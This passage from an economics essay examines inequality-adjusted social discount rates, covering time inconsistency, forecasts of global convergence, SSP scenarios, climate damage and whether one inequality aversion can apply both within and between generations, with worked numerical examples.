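For these numbers, again with logarithmic wellbeing at t = 0, the formula gives a rate of 1.7% when θ = 0 and 1.56% when θ = 0.2. As θ approaches 1, the rate falls to 1% and the richest group consumes everything. This matches the reported steady fall. If the extra weight goes to whichever group is worst off, as the welfare function requires, the rate instead rises from 1.7% to 1.9% at θ = 0.2 and reaches 2% at θ = 1/3, where all three groups consume the same amount. The reported fall therefore seems to come from giving the extra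 weight to a group that is not the worst off.

The same mistake may explain their surprising claim about deprived groups. Suppose a group's discontent depends on how far the planner's rate is from its own. In the two-group test, concern for equality always moves the planner's rate towards the poor group's and away from the rich group's, whichever is more patient. In the three-group example, the poorest group's rate is 3%, while the planner's falls from 1.7% towards 1%. That group would have good reason to complain, because the planner is taking consumption away from it. Poor people may well object to a low rate for other reasons, such as the hardship of saving more when they have little, but this example is not evidence that they would.

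Even with the groups in the right order, the formula keeps giving the extra weight to group 1 after that group has stopped being the worst off. In the two-group test, it would give the poor group 65% of consumption at θ = 0.5 and all of it at θ = 1. When the poor are the impatient group, the rate would rise to 2.3% and then to 3%, instead of stopping at 2%. Mousavi and Kohan Sefidi report a similar result for ten groups with very unequal wealth, where the favoured group overtakes most of the others. In a further simulation, all the groups have the same wealth, yet one still pulls far ahead.

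They see this as a warning about real policy, and it is their main reason for saying that support must not last too long. But a planner who maximised their welfare function would never let the favoured group overtake the others, because support would shift to the new worst-off group. Applying the function correctly would therefore prevent overtaking without a reset.

They also report that in the three-group example the rate rises over time before it levels off. But their solution implies that it should fall, because the impatient groups consume a shrinking share of the total, as the table of shares above shows. This makes it hard to accept their prediction that the rate will rise sharply if nobody revises it.

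The welfare function creates a further problem after t = 0. The planner finds the worst-off group by comparing discounted wellbeing, but each group discounts at its own rate. If two groups consume the same amount in year 50 and each has a wellbeing of 1, the discounted values are 0.61 for the group with a δ of 1% and 0.22 for the group with a δ of 3%. The planner would treat the more impatient group as much worse off. With η = 2, wellbeing is negative, so discounting brings it closer to zero and the more impatient group appears better off. Comparing undiscounted wellbeing would remove the problem.

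In this model, resetting θ once the groups consume the same amount either has no effect or undoes the equality, depending on whether wealth has also become equal. In the two-group test, the planner chooses θ = 0.286, consumption becomes equal and δ is 2%. If wealth is equal by then, the planner can set θ to zero without changing anything, because equal wealth alone produces equal consumption and a δ of 2%. If wealth is still divided 0.3 to 0.7, setting θ to zero returns consumption to 30% and 70%, and δ to its starting value.

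### When a new rate reverses an old decision

Even a well-founded reset could make a plan time-inconsistent. Suppose a planner can fund either a project that adds 100 units of wellbeing in year 30 or one that adds 150 units in year 50. With δ = 3%, the early project is worth 40.7 units today and the late one 33.5, so the planner chooses the early project. In year 20, the groups have become equal and the planner cuts δ to 1%. The early project is now worth 90.5 units and the late one 111.1. The planner abandons the early project ten years before it would have produced any benefit, and any money already spent on it is wasted.

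A smaller cut can also reverse the decision. The two projects are equally good at a δ of 2.03%, so the fall from 2.4% to 2% in the test above, where the rich are the impatient group, is just enough.

Whether a change in the rate causes this problem depends on why the rate changes. The problem does not arise if the rate changes only with circumstances. For example, the equal-shares rate drops once the groups are equal, but today's plan already includes that drop.

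The planner can also fix a schedule for δ in advance, such as 3% a year until year 20 and 1% a year after that. The early project is then worth 49.7 today and the late one 61.0, so the planner chooses the late project at the start and still prefers it in year 20. The planner's choices are consistent over time because the schedule ties each rate to calendar years.

A schedule based on the length of the delay lacks this property. Suppose the planner always discounts the next twenty years at 3% and everything beyond them at 1%. Today the projects have the same values as before, 49.7 and 61.0, so the planner chooses the late one. But in year 30 the early project would pay 100 at once, while the late one would still be twenty years away and worth only 82. The planner would then regret the choice. A government faces this risk if it appraises each project with a declining schedule of δ and restarts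 the schedule at every appraisal.

The remaining case is a planner who changes values along the way. The reset that Mousavi and Kohan Sefidi recommend is an example if it involves a new choice of θ or δ that today's calculations leave out. Such a reset is hard to justify as a plan. If the planner already believes that 1% will be the right δ after year 20, today's calculations should use 1% for those years too, and the reset becomes a schedule fixed in advance. If the planner does not believe this, they have no reason to promise the change now. A later planner who discovers a moral mistake may be right to reverse an earlier decision, but today's planner cannot know in advance when that will happen.

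### Can people with different patience agree on a consistent plan?

When people differ in patience, time inconsistency can arise without a reset. *Collective Dynamic Choice* (Jackson and Yariv, 2011) describes a couple, Constantine and Patience, who share everything they consume and choose whatever gives them the largest total wellbeing. Each day of delay multiplies the value of wellbeing by 0.5 for Constantine and 0.8 for Patience. They can have 10 units today or 15 tomorrow. Taking 10 today gives a total of 20, and waiting gives 15 × (0.5 + 0.8), or 19.5, so they take the 10.

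If both options come a day later, the 10 units are worth 13 in total and the 15 units 13.35, so the couple plans to wait. But if they repeat the calculation the next day, they face the original choice and take the 10. They keep planning to wait and then changing their minds, even though each of them would be consistent alone.

Jackson and Yariv prove that the problem is much more general. If people discount at different rates, any way of combining their preferences that respects unanimous choices must be time-inconsistent unless it follows one person's preferences. Voting does not solve this, because majorities can prefer plan A to B, B to C and C to A unless one voter decides everything. The published version, *Collective dynamic choice* (2015), includes both results.

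Jackson and Yariv also ran laboratory experiments in which one participant chose payments for others who discounted at different rates. Three-quarters of these planners favoured the present in the same way as the couple, and fewer than 2% were consistent. About a third maximised the total. The rest also tried to limit inequality, and those who cared about it most were inconsistent without following a single pattern. Mousavi and Kohan Sefidi cite the experiments but wrongly report that a quarter of the planners were consistent.

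Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, accept the mathematics but dispute the conclusion. They separate three properties that economists often confuse:

- Time consistency: a plan that is best today is still best tomorrow.
- Time invariance: the planner ranks future paths in the same way at every date, whatever has happened before.
- Stationarity: on any given day, adding the same first step to two plans does not change which of them is better.

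Any two of stationarity, time invariance and time consistency imply the third. The couple's preferences are not stationary, because the couple prefers the 10 when it comes today but the 15 when both are delayed by a day. Jackson and Yariv also assume time invariance by having the couple give both partners equal weight every morning. Without stationarity, the couple's preferences cannot be both invariant and consistent, but the couple can give up invariance and keep consistency.

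To keep to their plan, Constantine and Patience have to change their weights as time passes. Millner and Heal prove that a planner who maximises a weighted sum of wellbeing is consistent only if the planner multiplies each person's weight every period by that person's discount factor, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. Constantine and Patience start with a weight of a half each, and their daily discount factors are 0.5 and 0.8. A day later, their weights are in the ratio 0.5 to 0.8, or about 38% and 62%. Ten units at once are then worth 10, while 15 a day later are worth 15 × (0.38 × 0.5 + 0.62 × 0.8), or about 10.3, so they wait, as they had planned.

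After ten days, Constantine's weight is below 1%. For the poor and rich groups with rates of 3% and 1%, the same rule reduces the poor group's weight from 30% to 14% by year 50, as in the table of consumption shares. To stay consistent, an egalitarian planner whose poor group is the less patient one has to give that group less weight each year.

Millner and Heal offer a more sympathetic interpretation. If each person's welfare covers their whole life, including past years, a planner who gives these whole lives constant weights makes the same choices as one whose weights change. Constantine gets less later because he valued the early days most and has already had them. People's choices cannot reveal whether they see their own welfare this way, so whether a society should be consistent or invariant is an ethical question.

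The defence works best for a couple or a family firm, where the person who gives up later consumption also enjoyed the early consumption. It is much weaker for a plan that lasts a century, because the early consumption went to the great-grandparents of the people who are poor in year 100. It is hard to see why one generation's impatience should reduce the weight given to another. Millner and Heal themselves think that time invariance may describe decisions between generations better than decisions within a group.

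### Planners who cannot bind their successors

If later planners will reassess the future, today's planner can allow for their choices from the start. *On Time-Consistent Policy Rules for Heterogeneous Discounting Programs* (Drugeon and Wigniolle, 2015) treats the planner as a series of decision-makers, one for each period, who all use the same rule and expect their successors to use it too.

When one planner fixes everything at the start, only the most patient person still consumes anything in the very long run. If successive planners decide instead, people with equal weights and the same wellbeing function consume the same amount as each other in every period, however patient they are. The amount society saves then depends on an average of everyone's discount factors. In an example with logarithmic wellbeing, the impatient person gains from having successive planners, but total welfare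 is lower as measured by the planner at the start.

For an egalitarian, this is a more promising answer than a reset. The groups are equal from the beginning, no planner has a reason to depart from the rule, and nobody has to decide when balance has been reached. But it depends on each planner trusting the next one. In *Equilibrium policies when preferences are time inconsistent*, Ekeland and Lazrak (2008) study successive governments that discount later generations at a different rate from the one people apply to their own lives. They find a range of possible outcomes, each with its own long-run stock of capital. A government saves more if it expects its successors to save than if it expects them to spend. Announcing a future reset without saying exactly what it would be would make these expectations harder to form.

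### Whether the past should count

Consistent planners must take some account of history, which can conflict with helping whoever is worst off now. Miyagishima (2023), in *Time-consistent fair social choice*, gives the example of Al, who was born rich and wasted his money, and Bill, who was born poor and saved. Al consumes 20 in the first period and nothing afterwards, while Bill consumes nothing in the first period and 10 in every later one. Both give each period half the weight of the one before, so Al's life is as good as consuming 10 in every period, and Bill's is as good as consuming 5.

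In the second period, a planner who ignores the past would take 2 a period from Bill and give it to Al, who has nothing. But over their whole lives, this moves Al from the equivalent of 10 to 11 and Bill from 5 to 4. At the start, the same planner would have called that a transfer from the worse-off person to the better-off one. Miyagishima proves that no rule can avoid this conflict if it respects unanimous preferences, stays consistent over time and approves of transfers to the worst off regardless of what happened before. The result holds even when everyone is equally patient.

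Miyagishima gives up the unconditional transfers. The proposed rule converts each person's whole life, past and future, into a steady level of consumption and then applies maximin to these levels. It is time-consistent, and it does not always penalize people for past consumption. If Al had consumed only a little more than Bill in the first period and then fallen into poverty, his life as a whole could be worse than Bill's, and the rule would help him. In the original example, though, it leaves Al with nothing for the rest of his life, which many people would find too harsh.

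This approach gives a planner a principled reason to depart from time invariance, but it does not support resetting the rate as soon as consumption becomes equal. The people in the poor group, who started at 10 while others had 40, did not waste an inheritance. Even after their consumption catches up in year 20, their lives as a whole are worse than those of people who were always rich, so a planner who followed the rule would keep favouring them. Only people born after year 20 would start out equal.

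## Whether inequality will fall over the planning period

An inequality-adjusted discount rate is higher than the Ramsey rate if inequality falls and lower if inequality rises, so using one requires a forecast of inequality. Global inequality fell for about three decades, largely because of growth in China and India. That fall has nearly stopped, but the scenarios that climate economists use assume that poor countries will catch up quickly.

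### The record since 1980

Economists often measure inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 if everyone has the same income and 100 if one person has all of it. *The Three Eras of Global Inequality 1820–2020* (Milanovic, 2024) puts the global index at about 50 around the time of the Industrial Revolution and 62 just before the First World War. *Global Inequality and Economic Growth* (Garcia Rojas, Yonzan and Lakner, 2025) uses household surveys from 170 countries and reports that the index fell from 70 in 1990 to 62 in 2019, rose slightly during the pandemic and stood at 61.4 in 2024.

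They also calculate the mean log deviation, the logarithm of average income minus the average of people's log incomes. This measure is convenient here because at η = 1 the Atkinson index is 1 − e^(−mean log deviation). It also splits exactly into inequality between countries and inequality within them.

| | Mean log deviation | Between countries | Within countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 0.997 | 0.753 | 0.244 |
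| 2010 | 0.815 | 0.545 | 0.270 |
| 2019 | 0.723 | 0.480 | 0.243 |
| 2020 | 0.738 | 0.504 | 0.234 |
| 2024 | 0.720 | 0.487 | 0.233 |

In 1990 the world could have lost 63% of its income and been no worse off if it had shared the rest equally. By 2024 the figure was 51%. Under the median rule with η = 1, the fall in inequality between 1990 and 2019 would have added 0.9 percentage points to the discount rate, while the change between 2019 and 2024 would have added less than 0.1.

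*Global Economic Inequality*, the first chapter of the World Inequality Lab's 2026 report, combines surveys with tax records and national accounts, and finds less improvement. The poorer half of the world's adults received 6% of income in 1980 and 8% in 2025, while the top tenth's share rose from 52% to 53%. The poorer half's incomes grew by 1.8% a year and the top tenth's by 1.2%, but the incomes of the richest 0.1% grew faster than either.

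The two groups also disagree about how much of global inequality is within countries. In the survey data, differences within countries account for a third of the total. Bothe, Chancel and colleagues (2025), in *Global Income Inequality by 2050*, put the share at 65%, up from 42% in 1980. They use the Theil index, which gives more weight to the top of the distribution, and surveys tend to miss the richest people. The disagreement matters little for the equal-shares discount rate, because the formula gives almost no value to an extra unit for a very rich person.

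The formula also depends on consumption rather than income. Crespo Cuaresma, Kharas and Suman (2026), in *The present and future of global inequality*, estimate that the top tenth consumed about 40 times as much per person as the poorer half in 2000 and 18 times as much in 2025. They expect the ratio to keep falling until 2035, unless barriers to trade and investment stop poor countries from catching up.

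### How much was China, and has the catch-up ended?

Paul and Sumner, two development researchers, calculate a Gini index (from 0 to 1) of inequality between countries' average incomes, weighted by population. It fell from 0.68 in 1990 to 0.44 in 2015 and has hardly changed since. The fall was entirely due to China and India. Without them, the index rose from 0.55 in 1990 to 0.62 in 2024.

China's growth can't keep reducing global inequality, because as the country's average income rises above the world's, further growth there begins to increase it. Garcia Rojas and colleagues project that if every country kept its growth rate of 2010 to 2019, the global Gini index would fall slowly to 60.3 in the early 2040s and then rise.

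For a time, other poor countries seemed to be catching up as well. Patel, Sandefur and Subramanian (2021), in *The New Era of Unconditional Convergence*, found that poorer countries had been growing faster than richer ones since the mid-1990s. In January 2026, they reversed their conclusion in "We Were Wrong About Convergence". According to *Is GDP a kind of factory?*, an essay about the reversal, they now find that poor countries are falling behind again. The essay also describes the writer David Oks's argument that the catch-up came from China's demand for copper, soybeans, iron and oil, and ended when that demand slowed in the mid-2010s.

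Recent data fit this account. In June 2026 the World Bank (2026) forecast that by 2028 developing economies other than China and India would have gone nearly a decade without narrowing their income gap with advanced economies. In January it had reported that about a quarter of developing economies had lower income per head at the end of 2025 than in 2019.

Gaps can also narrow because rich countries do worse. Imam (2026) argues in *Convergence from Above* that some apparent catch-up may reflect a decline in richer economies' long-run prospects. That kind of convergence gives a planner little reason to raise the equal-shares rate, because it does not make the poor better off.

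### Why long-run scenarios converge

Most climate-economy studies take their forecasts of income and population from the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs), five scenarios that run to 2100. SSP1 describes sustainable and inclusive growth, SSP2 a continuation of moderate trends, SSP3 rivalry between regions, SSP4 deep inequality, and SSP5 rapid growth powered by fossil fuels.

All five include some catch-up because of how economists project productivity. In the model that Dellink, Chateau and colleagues (2024), in *Updating the economic projections of the SSPs*, describe, each country has its own technological frontier and closes part of the gap every year:

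productivity next year = productivity this year × (frontier / productivity this year)^ρ

If ρ is 0.02, a country at a quarter of its frontier gains 2.8% a year from catching up, a country at half gains 1.4%, and a country at the frontier gains nothing. The frontier also moves, and a badly regulated economy has a lower frontier, so a poor country may not catch up completely. But the scenarios differ mainly in how fast the gap closes.

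Between 2024 and 2050, income per head in low-income countries grows by an average of 2.4% a year in SSP3 and 5.6% in SSP5, whereas it shrank by 0.1% a year between 2010 and 2019. Garcia Rojas and colleagues call the scenarios very optimistic for these countries, although they note that some formerly poor countries have grown as fast.

IIASA's *Basic Drivers* (2025) presents an update that accounts for the pandemic and other recent events, though Dellink and colleagues kept the original storylines and most of the method. *GDP Projections under the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways* (Crespo Cuaresma and Zellmann, 2024) revises a separate set of projections, which now have lower income per head in every scenario and slower convergence. *Long-Term Projections of the World Economy* (Liu and McKibbin) finds that long-run forecasts are broadly similar for rich economies but differ widely for developing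 regions, whose growth matters most for the adjusted rate.

The update does not yet include new projections of inequality within countries, so researchers still rely on *Income inequality projections for the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs)* (Rao, Sauer and colleagues, 2018). Rao and colleagues estimated how national Gini indices changed in 44 countries between 1980 and 2010. Productivity growth raised inequality and education lowered it. There was also an unexplained upward trend of 0.26 points a year. They phase this trend out by 2050 in SSP1 and SSP5 and by 2075 in SSP2, but continue it in SSP3 and SSP4. In SSP2, inequality within countries rises everywhere except Latin America. The projections extend to 2100, but Rao and colleagues consider them less reliable after 2050.

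### What climate damage does to the gap

The SSPs leave out climate damage, which is likely to hurt the poor most. Bothe and colleagues add it to SSP2, using two published estimates of how warming affects each country's income if emissions are very high. In the milder estimate, damage lowers average income in 2050 by 10% in low-income countries and 1% in high-income ones. In the more severe estimate, low-income countries lose 35% and high-income countries gain 4%.

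Bothe and colleagues assume that, within each country, someone with twice the income loses only 1.56 times as much to climate damage, so poorer people lose a larger share of their income. Without climate damage, the poorer half of the world would increase its share of after-tax income from 9.7% in 2023 to 11.1% in 2050. Under the milder estimate of damage, its share in 2050 would be about 10.3%. Under the severe estimate, it would be 5.8%, which is lower than in the 1980s.

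Bothe and colleagues conclude that climate damage could cancel the poorer half's entire gain. In their figures, this happens only under the severe damage estimate. Under the milder one, the poorer half loses a little over half of its gain. The comparison is rough because the damage estimates cover fewer countries than the original projection.

### Convergence that the plan has to produce

All these projections describe what may happen without a new plan for equality, but other scenarios describe what one could achieve. The Global Justice Project's *Global Justice Report* (2026) includes full equality between countries among its goals for the period to 2100. In *Prosperity within Limits* (2026), every country reaches an income of €60,000 a head, with growth of 0 to 0.5% a year in today's richest regions and 3 to 4% in the poorest. Bothe and colleagues calculate that the poorer half's share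 of world income could reach 20% by 2050 if countries copied the most equal countries at their own income level.

A planner can't simply put such figures into the discount rate, because they depend on policies that the planner will use the rate to judge. Suppose the poor group in the two-group example will stay at 10 unless it invests in schools. It pays for the schools and gets the benefits. The first schools earn 8% a year, and each percentage point that the investment adds to the group's annual growth lowers the return on further schools by two percentage points. With δ = 0 and η = 2, the group's discount rate is twice its growth rate.

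The programme is the right size when growth reaches 2%, because the return on another school and the discount rate are then both 4%. A planner who used 0%, the rate for a stagnant group, would keep building until another school earned nothing. A planner who assumed full convergence would use 7.7% and stop almost at once, which would leave the group at about 11 in year 50 and prevent the convergence the planner had assumed.

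The planner has to find the policy and the rate together, by choosing the plan that maximises the welfare function and then deriving the rate from it. Recalculating the rate after each attempt would make it alternate between 0% and 8% here. A rate of 0% leads to 4% growth, which implies a rate of 8%. A rate of 8% rules out the whole programme, which brings the rate back to 0%.

The discount rate must also allow for the chance that the plan to reduce inequality fails. In the original two-group example, a unit for everyone in year 50 is worth 0.04 today if the groups converge fully and 0.95 if the poor group stays at 10. If the plan has a 90% chance of success and the project yields the same benefits either way, the probability-weighted average of these values implies a rate of 4.1%, compared with 6.4% if success were certain. A 10% chance of failure therefore cancels almost the whole adjustment.

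### Which way the adjustment points

The table applies the formulas to the world, divided into the World Bank's four country income groups, from 2024 to 2050. It uses incomes from Bothe and colleagues and growth rates from Garcia Rojas and colleagues, with δ = 0 and η = 2. It leaves out inequality within the groups and changes in their relative populations.

| | Ramsey rule | Equal shares | Shares that follow consumption |
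|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of 2010–2019 continues | 3.6% | 1.7% | 3.4% |
| SSP1 | 5.4% | 8.2% | 6.4% |
| SSP2 | 4.4% | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| SSP3 | 2.6% | 4.1% | 3.1% |
| SSP4 | 4.3% | 5.1% | 4.7% |
| SSP5 | 6.7% | 9.6% | 7.7% |
| SSP2 with milder climate damage | 4.0% | 5.9% | 4.7% |
| SSP2 with severe climate damage | 3.4% | 3.5% | 3.3% |

Adjusting for changes in inequality raises the discount rate for a global project in all five scenarios. The increase is least certain in SSP4, where growing inequality within countries could cancel it. Severe climate damage removes almost all of the increase in SSP2, so an emission cut that helps most when damage is severe should not be discounted at the higher rate.

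If recent growth continues, the adjustment lowers the discount rate, even though the global Gini index falls slightly. This is because low-income countries have about 5% of the world's adults but 44% of the weight in the equal-shares formula, and their incomes are not growing. A planner who relied on the Gini index would therefore adjust the rate in the wrong direction.

Emmerling's estimate of a global rate twice the Ramsey rate depends on projected convergence, which has little support in the record since 2015. If SSP2 and a continuation of recent growth are equally likely, averaging present values gives an equal-shares rate of 3.4%, compared with 4.0% for the Ramsey rule. On current evidence, expected convergence is not a good reason for a planner to use a higher rate for global projects.

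The adjustment lowers the discount rate for a project in a country where consumption inequality is rising, as it seems to be in the United States. Crespo Cuaresma and colleagues find that the top tenth's share of consumption there has risen from 31% to 33% since 2000, and Rao and colleagues project a slight rise in income inequality even in SSP1.

Taxes and transfers could offset a rise in pre-tax inequality. Bothe and colleagues project that the poorer half's share of pre-tax income in North America and Oceania will fall by 1.8 percentage points by 2050, but that taxes and transfers will give that half another 2.1% of national income. The adjustment to the discount rate would then be close to zero. In India, researchers disagree even about the past trend. Bothe and colleagues report a sharp rise in income inequality, while Crespo Cuaresma and colleagues find that the top tenth's share of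 consumption has fallen from about 40% to 35% since 2000.

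## Whether one attitude to inequality can serve within and between generations

A planner with a reliable forecast of inequality would still need a value for η. The Ramsey framework uses the same value for inequality among the living, inequality between generations and risk.

With η = 2, a planner gives 16 times as much weight to an extra unit of consumption for someone who consumes 10 as for someone who consumes 40. If average consumption grows at 2% a year, it quadruples in 69 years, so with δ = 0 the same planner gives a unit in year 69 a sixteenth of the weight of a unit today. Few governments apply the 16-to-1 weighting to people in other countries. A government that would take at most two units from its own citizens to give one unit to foreigners a quarter as rich is behaving as if η were 0.5. At that value, the discount rate would be 1% instead of 4%, and a unit in year 69 would be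 worth half a unit today.

### The case for a single value

An impartial planner thinks the value of an extra unit of consumption should not depend on where or when the person who receives it lives. Suppose Ann consumes 10 today, Ben consumes 40 today and Cleo will consume 40 in fifty years. With δ = 0, Ben and Cleo have equal claims, because they are equally rich.

Suppose the planner uses an aversion of 3 between contemporaries and 1 between people who live at different times. A cent for Ann is then worth 64 times as much as a cent for Ben, but only 4 times as much as a cent for Cleo. The planner therefore refuses to take ten cents from Cleo to give Ann one. But the planner is willing to move ten cents from Cleo to Ben, and then to take ten cents from Ben to give Ann one. Together, these two steps produce the outcome the planner refused. A planner who wants separate aversions therefore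 cannot simply choose one for each pair of people.

The impartial view is also stronger if η describes a fact about people. Venmans and Groom (2021), in *Social Discounting, Inequality Aversion, and the Environment*, point out that η can combine how quickly extra consumption loses its benefit as a person gets richer with how much priority the planner gives to people whose wellbeing is low. If each has a value of 0.5, their formula gives a combined η of 0.75. An extra unit of consumption then does twice as much good for Ann as for Ben, and the planner values it 2.8 times as much when it goes to Ann. How quickly consumption loses its benefit should not depend on whether Ann and Ben are contemporaries. Only the priority given to people with low wellbeing is a value judgement that a planner could make differently within and between generations.

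### Reasons for using more than one

Many people think they owe more to their compatriots or their children than to strangers. One philosopher in Nesje, Drupp and colleagues' survey of experts on discounting, *Philosophers and Economists Can Agree on the Intergenerational Discount Rate*, defends giving more weight to those "nearer and dearer to us".

But this is a reason to give strangers' wellbeing less weight, not to be less averse to inequality. Suppose a planner with η = 2 counts foreigners' wellbeing at a fifth of compatriots'. A unit of consumption for a foreigner who consumes 10 is then worth 3.2 times as much as a unit for a compatriot who consumes 40, and a unit for a foreigner who also consumes 40 is worth 0.2 times as much. Weighting everyone's wellbeing equally and lowering η to 0.84 also gives 3.2 for the poor foreigner, but the rich foreigner then counts as much as the rich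 compatriot. A lower η therefore does not express partiality, which δ already expresses between generations.

Responsibility for harm is a better reason to use more than one value of η. Another philosopher in the survey recommends an η of 0 for wrongful harm to future generations, such as climate change, and 1.5 for everything else. Someone who damages another person's property usually owes the same compensation whether the owner is rich or poor. With 2% growth and δ = 0, harm in year 50 would count in full at η = 0, but at 22% of its value at η = 1.5.

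Responsibility can also be a reason to give inequality between groups more weight than inequality within them. In *Measuring inequality and welfare when some inequalities matter more than others*, Fleurbaey, Moramarco and Peragine (2024) give priority to differences linked to race, gender or parents' background, because people cannot choose these. Nobody chooses their country or century of birth either, so the same reasoning would support a higher aversion to inequality between countries and generations. People who favour using several inequality aversion parameters can therefore disagree about which should be larger.

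### Two aversions in one welfare function

A planner can avoid the problem with Ann, Ben and Cleo by building the welfare function in two steps. The first step reduces each generation to its equally distributed equivalent, Q, using an aversion η_w that applies within generations. The second adds up these levels over time, using an aversion η_b that applies between generations:

Q(t) = (average of c^(1−η_w) at date t)^(1/(1−η_w))

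W = sum over all dates t of e^(−δt) × Q(t)^(1−η_b) / (1−η_b)

If either aversion equals 1, logarithms replace the powers in that step. Van der Ploeg and colleagues separate the two aversions in this way for discounting, and Fleurbaey and colleagues derive a similar function for social groups. Nesje and Piacquadio instead separate time from inequality, and they cover only inequality between dates.

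In this function, a unit for someone who consumes c at date t has a value proportional to

e^(−δt) × c^(−η_w) × Q(t)^(η_w−η_b)

The last factor cancels between contemporaries. With η_w = 2, a unit for the poor group in the two-group example is still worth 16 times a unit for the rich group. If both groups keep their shares while consumption grows at 2%, Q also grows at 2%. With η_b = 1, the discount rate is then 2% instead of 4%. The planner can therefore care a great deal about today's poor without discounting the future so heavily.

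The disadvantage is that the value of helping one person depends on how much others in the same generation consume. Today's poor consume 10 in a generation with a Q of 16. In a generation where everyone consumed 10, Q would be 10, and a unit of consumption for one of its members would be worth only 62.5% as much as a unit for an equally poor person today. It is hard to see why a poor person should have a weaker claim to help because they have no rich contemporaries. If living among richer people makes poverty worse, that effect could be included directly in the measure of wellbeing.

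The order in which a planner combines consumption across families and over time also matters, as Berger and Emmerling (2017) show in *Welfare as Simple(x) Equity Equivalents*. Suppose two families in one society take turns, each consuming 10 in one generation and 40 in the other. In a second society, one family consumes 10 in both generations and the other consumes 40 in both. With η_w = 2, η_b = 1 and δ = 0, a planner who evaluates each generation first values both societies at 16. A planner who starts by evaluating each family over time values the society that takes turns at 20 and the other at 16. If both aversions were 2, the order would make no difference.

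Berger and Emmerling also include a separate aversion to risk. Fleurbaey and Zuber (2015), in *Discounting, beyond Utilitarianism*, separate risk from inequality by using the expected value of the equally distributed equivalent, which changes the Ramsey formula.

### Minding inequality more at home

Many people find inequality within their own country worse than inequality between countries, and inequality among the living worse than inequality between generations. Fleurbaey and Zuber (2024), in *Unequal inequality aversion within and among countries and generations*, ask whether a welfare function can express this preference, whatever the reason for it. They find that it can do so only in a limited way, starting from situations where the countries are alike in specific respects. In some cases, a planner may even need to be more averse to inequality between countries than within them.

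The two-step function illustrates why, with countries in place of generations. Suppose North has three people who consume 40 and one who consumes 10, while South has three who consume 10 and one who consumes 40. At η_w = 2, North's Q is 22.9 and South's is 12.3. The table gives the harm done by moving a small sum from someone who consumes 10 to someone who consumes 40. In each column, the harm from a transfer within South is set at 100.

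| Who loses and who gains | η_b = 1 | η_b = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| South's poor to South's rich | 100 | 100 |
| North's poor to North's rich | 186 | 54 |
| South's poor to North's rich | 94 | 103 |
| North's poor to South's rich | 191 | 51 |

A planner who minds inequality more at home should find a transfer across the border less harmful than a domestic transfer that takes from the same poor person. With η_b = 1, this is true when South's poor lose (a harm of 94 across the border against 100 at home) but false when North's poor lose (191 against 186). With η_b = 3, it is the other way round. Choosing a lower aversion between countries increases the value of a unit for everyone in the better-off country, including the poor person there, but does not make the border itself matter.

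The same problem arises if North and South are two generations. A planner who lowers η_b to protect a richer future generation also raises the claims of that generation's rich relative to those of people today. Fleurbaey and Zuber suggest new welfare functions that compare people in pairs and then combine the results, but these lack the simplicity that makes the Ramsey rule useful to governments.

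The opposite priority is easier to express. Fleurbaey and colleagues consider cases where the advantaged group is at least as well off as the disadvantaged one at every rank, as North is here. They require that a transfer from the disadvantaged group's poor to the advantaged group's rich do more harm than a similar transfer within the advantaged group. Higher aversion to inequality between groups meets this requirement, as in the right-hand column, where the figures are 103 and 54.

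### Surveys of the public

Sælen, Dietz and colleagues (2009), in *Siblings, Not Triplets*, surveyed more than 3,000 people and found that their attitudes to risk, income inequality between places and income inequality over time were only weakly correlated. Someone's dislike of inequality today is therefore a poor guide to how they would discount benefits for richer people in the future.

Correlations can also be weak because the questions are difficult and people answer them inconsistently. Kimball, Reck and colleagues (2024), in *Diminishing Marginal Utility Revisited*, tried to allow for this with an American telephone survey from 2005. They questioned 278 people and asked 207 of them the same questions again six months later to estimate how much of the variation was error.

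To measure aversion to inequality, the researchers asked whether $1,000 would make a bigger difference to a family like the respondent's than a larger sum would to a family with twice the income. Someone who thinks that $1,000 for the first family matters as much as $4,000 for the second has an η of 2, because 2² = 4. To measure attitudes to time, they asked whether people would rather pay $200 for a necessary purchase now or a larger amount in a year, first with a constant income and then with one that was about to double. They also asked about risky jobs, and asked 97 parents of adult children about helping a child who had less to live on.

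The median values ranged from 0.6 for shifting spending over time to 13.2 for gifts to children. Aversion to inequality correlated at about 0.3 with aversion to risk, while attitudes to time were unrelated to the other measures. Answers to two versions of the inequality questions correlated at 0.84, so measurement error alone is unlikely to explain the weak correlations between measures.

These results are strong evidence against using one η to describe how people make all these choices. They are weaker evidence about fairness between generations, since the questions about time concerned people's own spending a year later. Kimball and colleagues left out the answers of people who denied that $1,000 was worth more to a poor family than to a rich one, which slightly raises the average aversion to inequality.

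### An experiment on forests, air and soil

Venmans and Groom asked directly about public decisions. Their participants, 363 students at the University of Mons in Belgium, acted as officials in an environmental agency. In one task, a company wanted to close part of a forest to visitors in order to extract sand. The students chose between a larger closure in a region with 15% forest cover and a smaller one in a region with 10%. The researchers varied the sizes until a student switched, and calculated η from the ratio at that point:

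η = ln(larger closure / smaller closure) / ln(1.5)

Other tasks compared closures today with closures in twenty years, with either the future or the present having 50% more forest than the other. Consumption stayed the same in most tasks, so the answers mainly measure aversion to environmental inequality. In the questions about soil fertility over time, however, income rose or fell with the environment, so those answers may also reflect attitudes to income.

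| Comparison | Estimated η | Closure in the greener setting that is as bad as a closure of 1 in the other |
|---|---|---|
| Two regions today | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| Today and a future with less forest | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Today and a future with more forest | 1.4 | 1.8 |

The last column leaves out pure time preference, which Venmans and Groom estimated separately at 0.9% a year. The estimates also cover air pollution and soil fertility, which gave similar results. Repeating the experiment with 183 students in 2020 produced much the same pattern. But the students found the tasks hard, and the researchers discarded 27% of the switching points because the answers were inconsistent.

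If the same figures held for consumption, a planner with δ = 0 and 2% growth would discount at 2.8% using the value of η for a better future, but at 5.8% using the value for two regions today. A government that took η from people's views on present inequality would use a discount rate about twice as high as those people wanted.

Green Party and left-wing voters were the most averse to inequality between regions, but less averse than others when the future would be greener. Centre and liberal-right voters gave similar answers in all three settings, so their answers were closer to the Ramsey rule. A single η therefore fits some political views better than others.

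Even separate values for inequality within and between generations would not fit the results, because the students treated an improving future differently from a worsening one. Disque, Drupp and Groom (2026), in *An experimental test of dual discounting for consumption and the environment*, also found that estimates depend on whether growth is positive or negative, and they rejected central assumptions of the usual wellbeing function. But their estimates for private consumption differed markedly from those for the environment, which is a reason not to apply the Belgian estimates directly to consumption.

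### Experts and tax schedules

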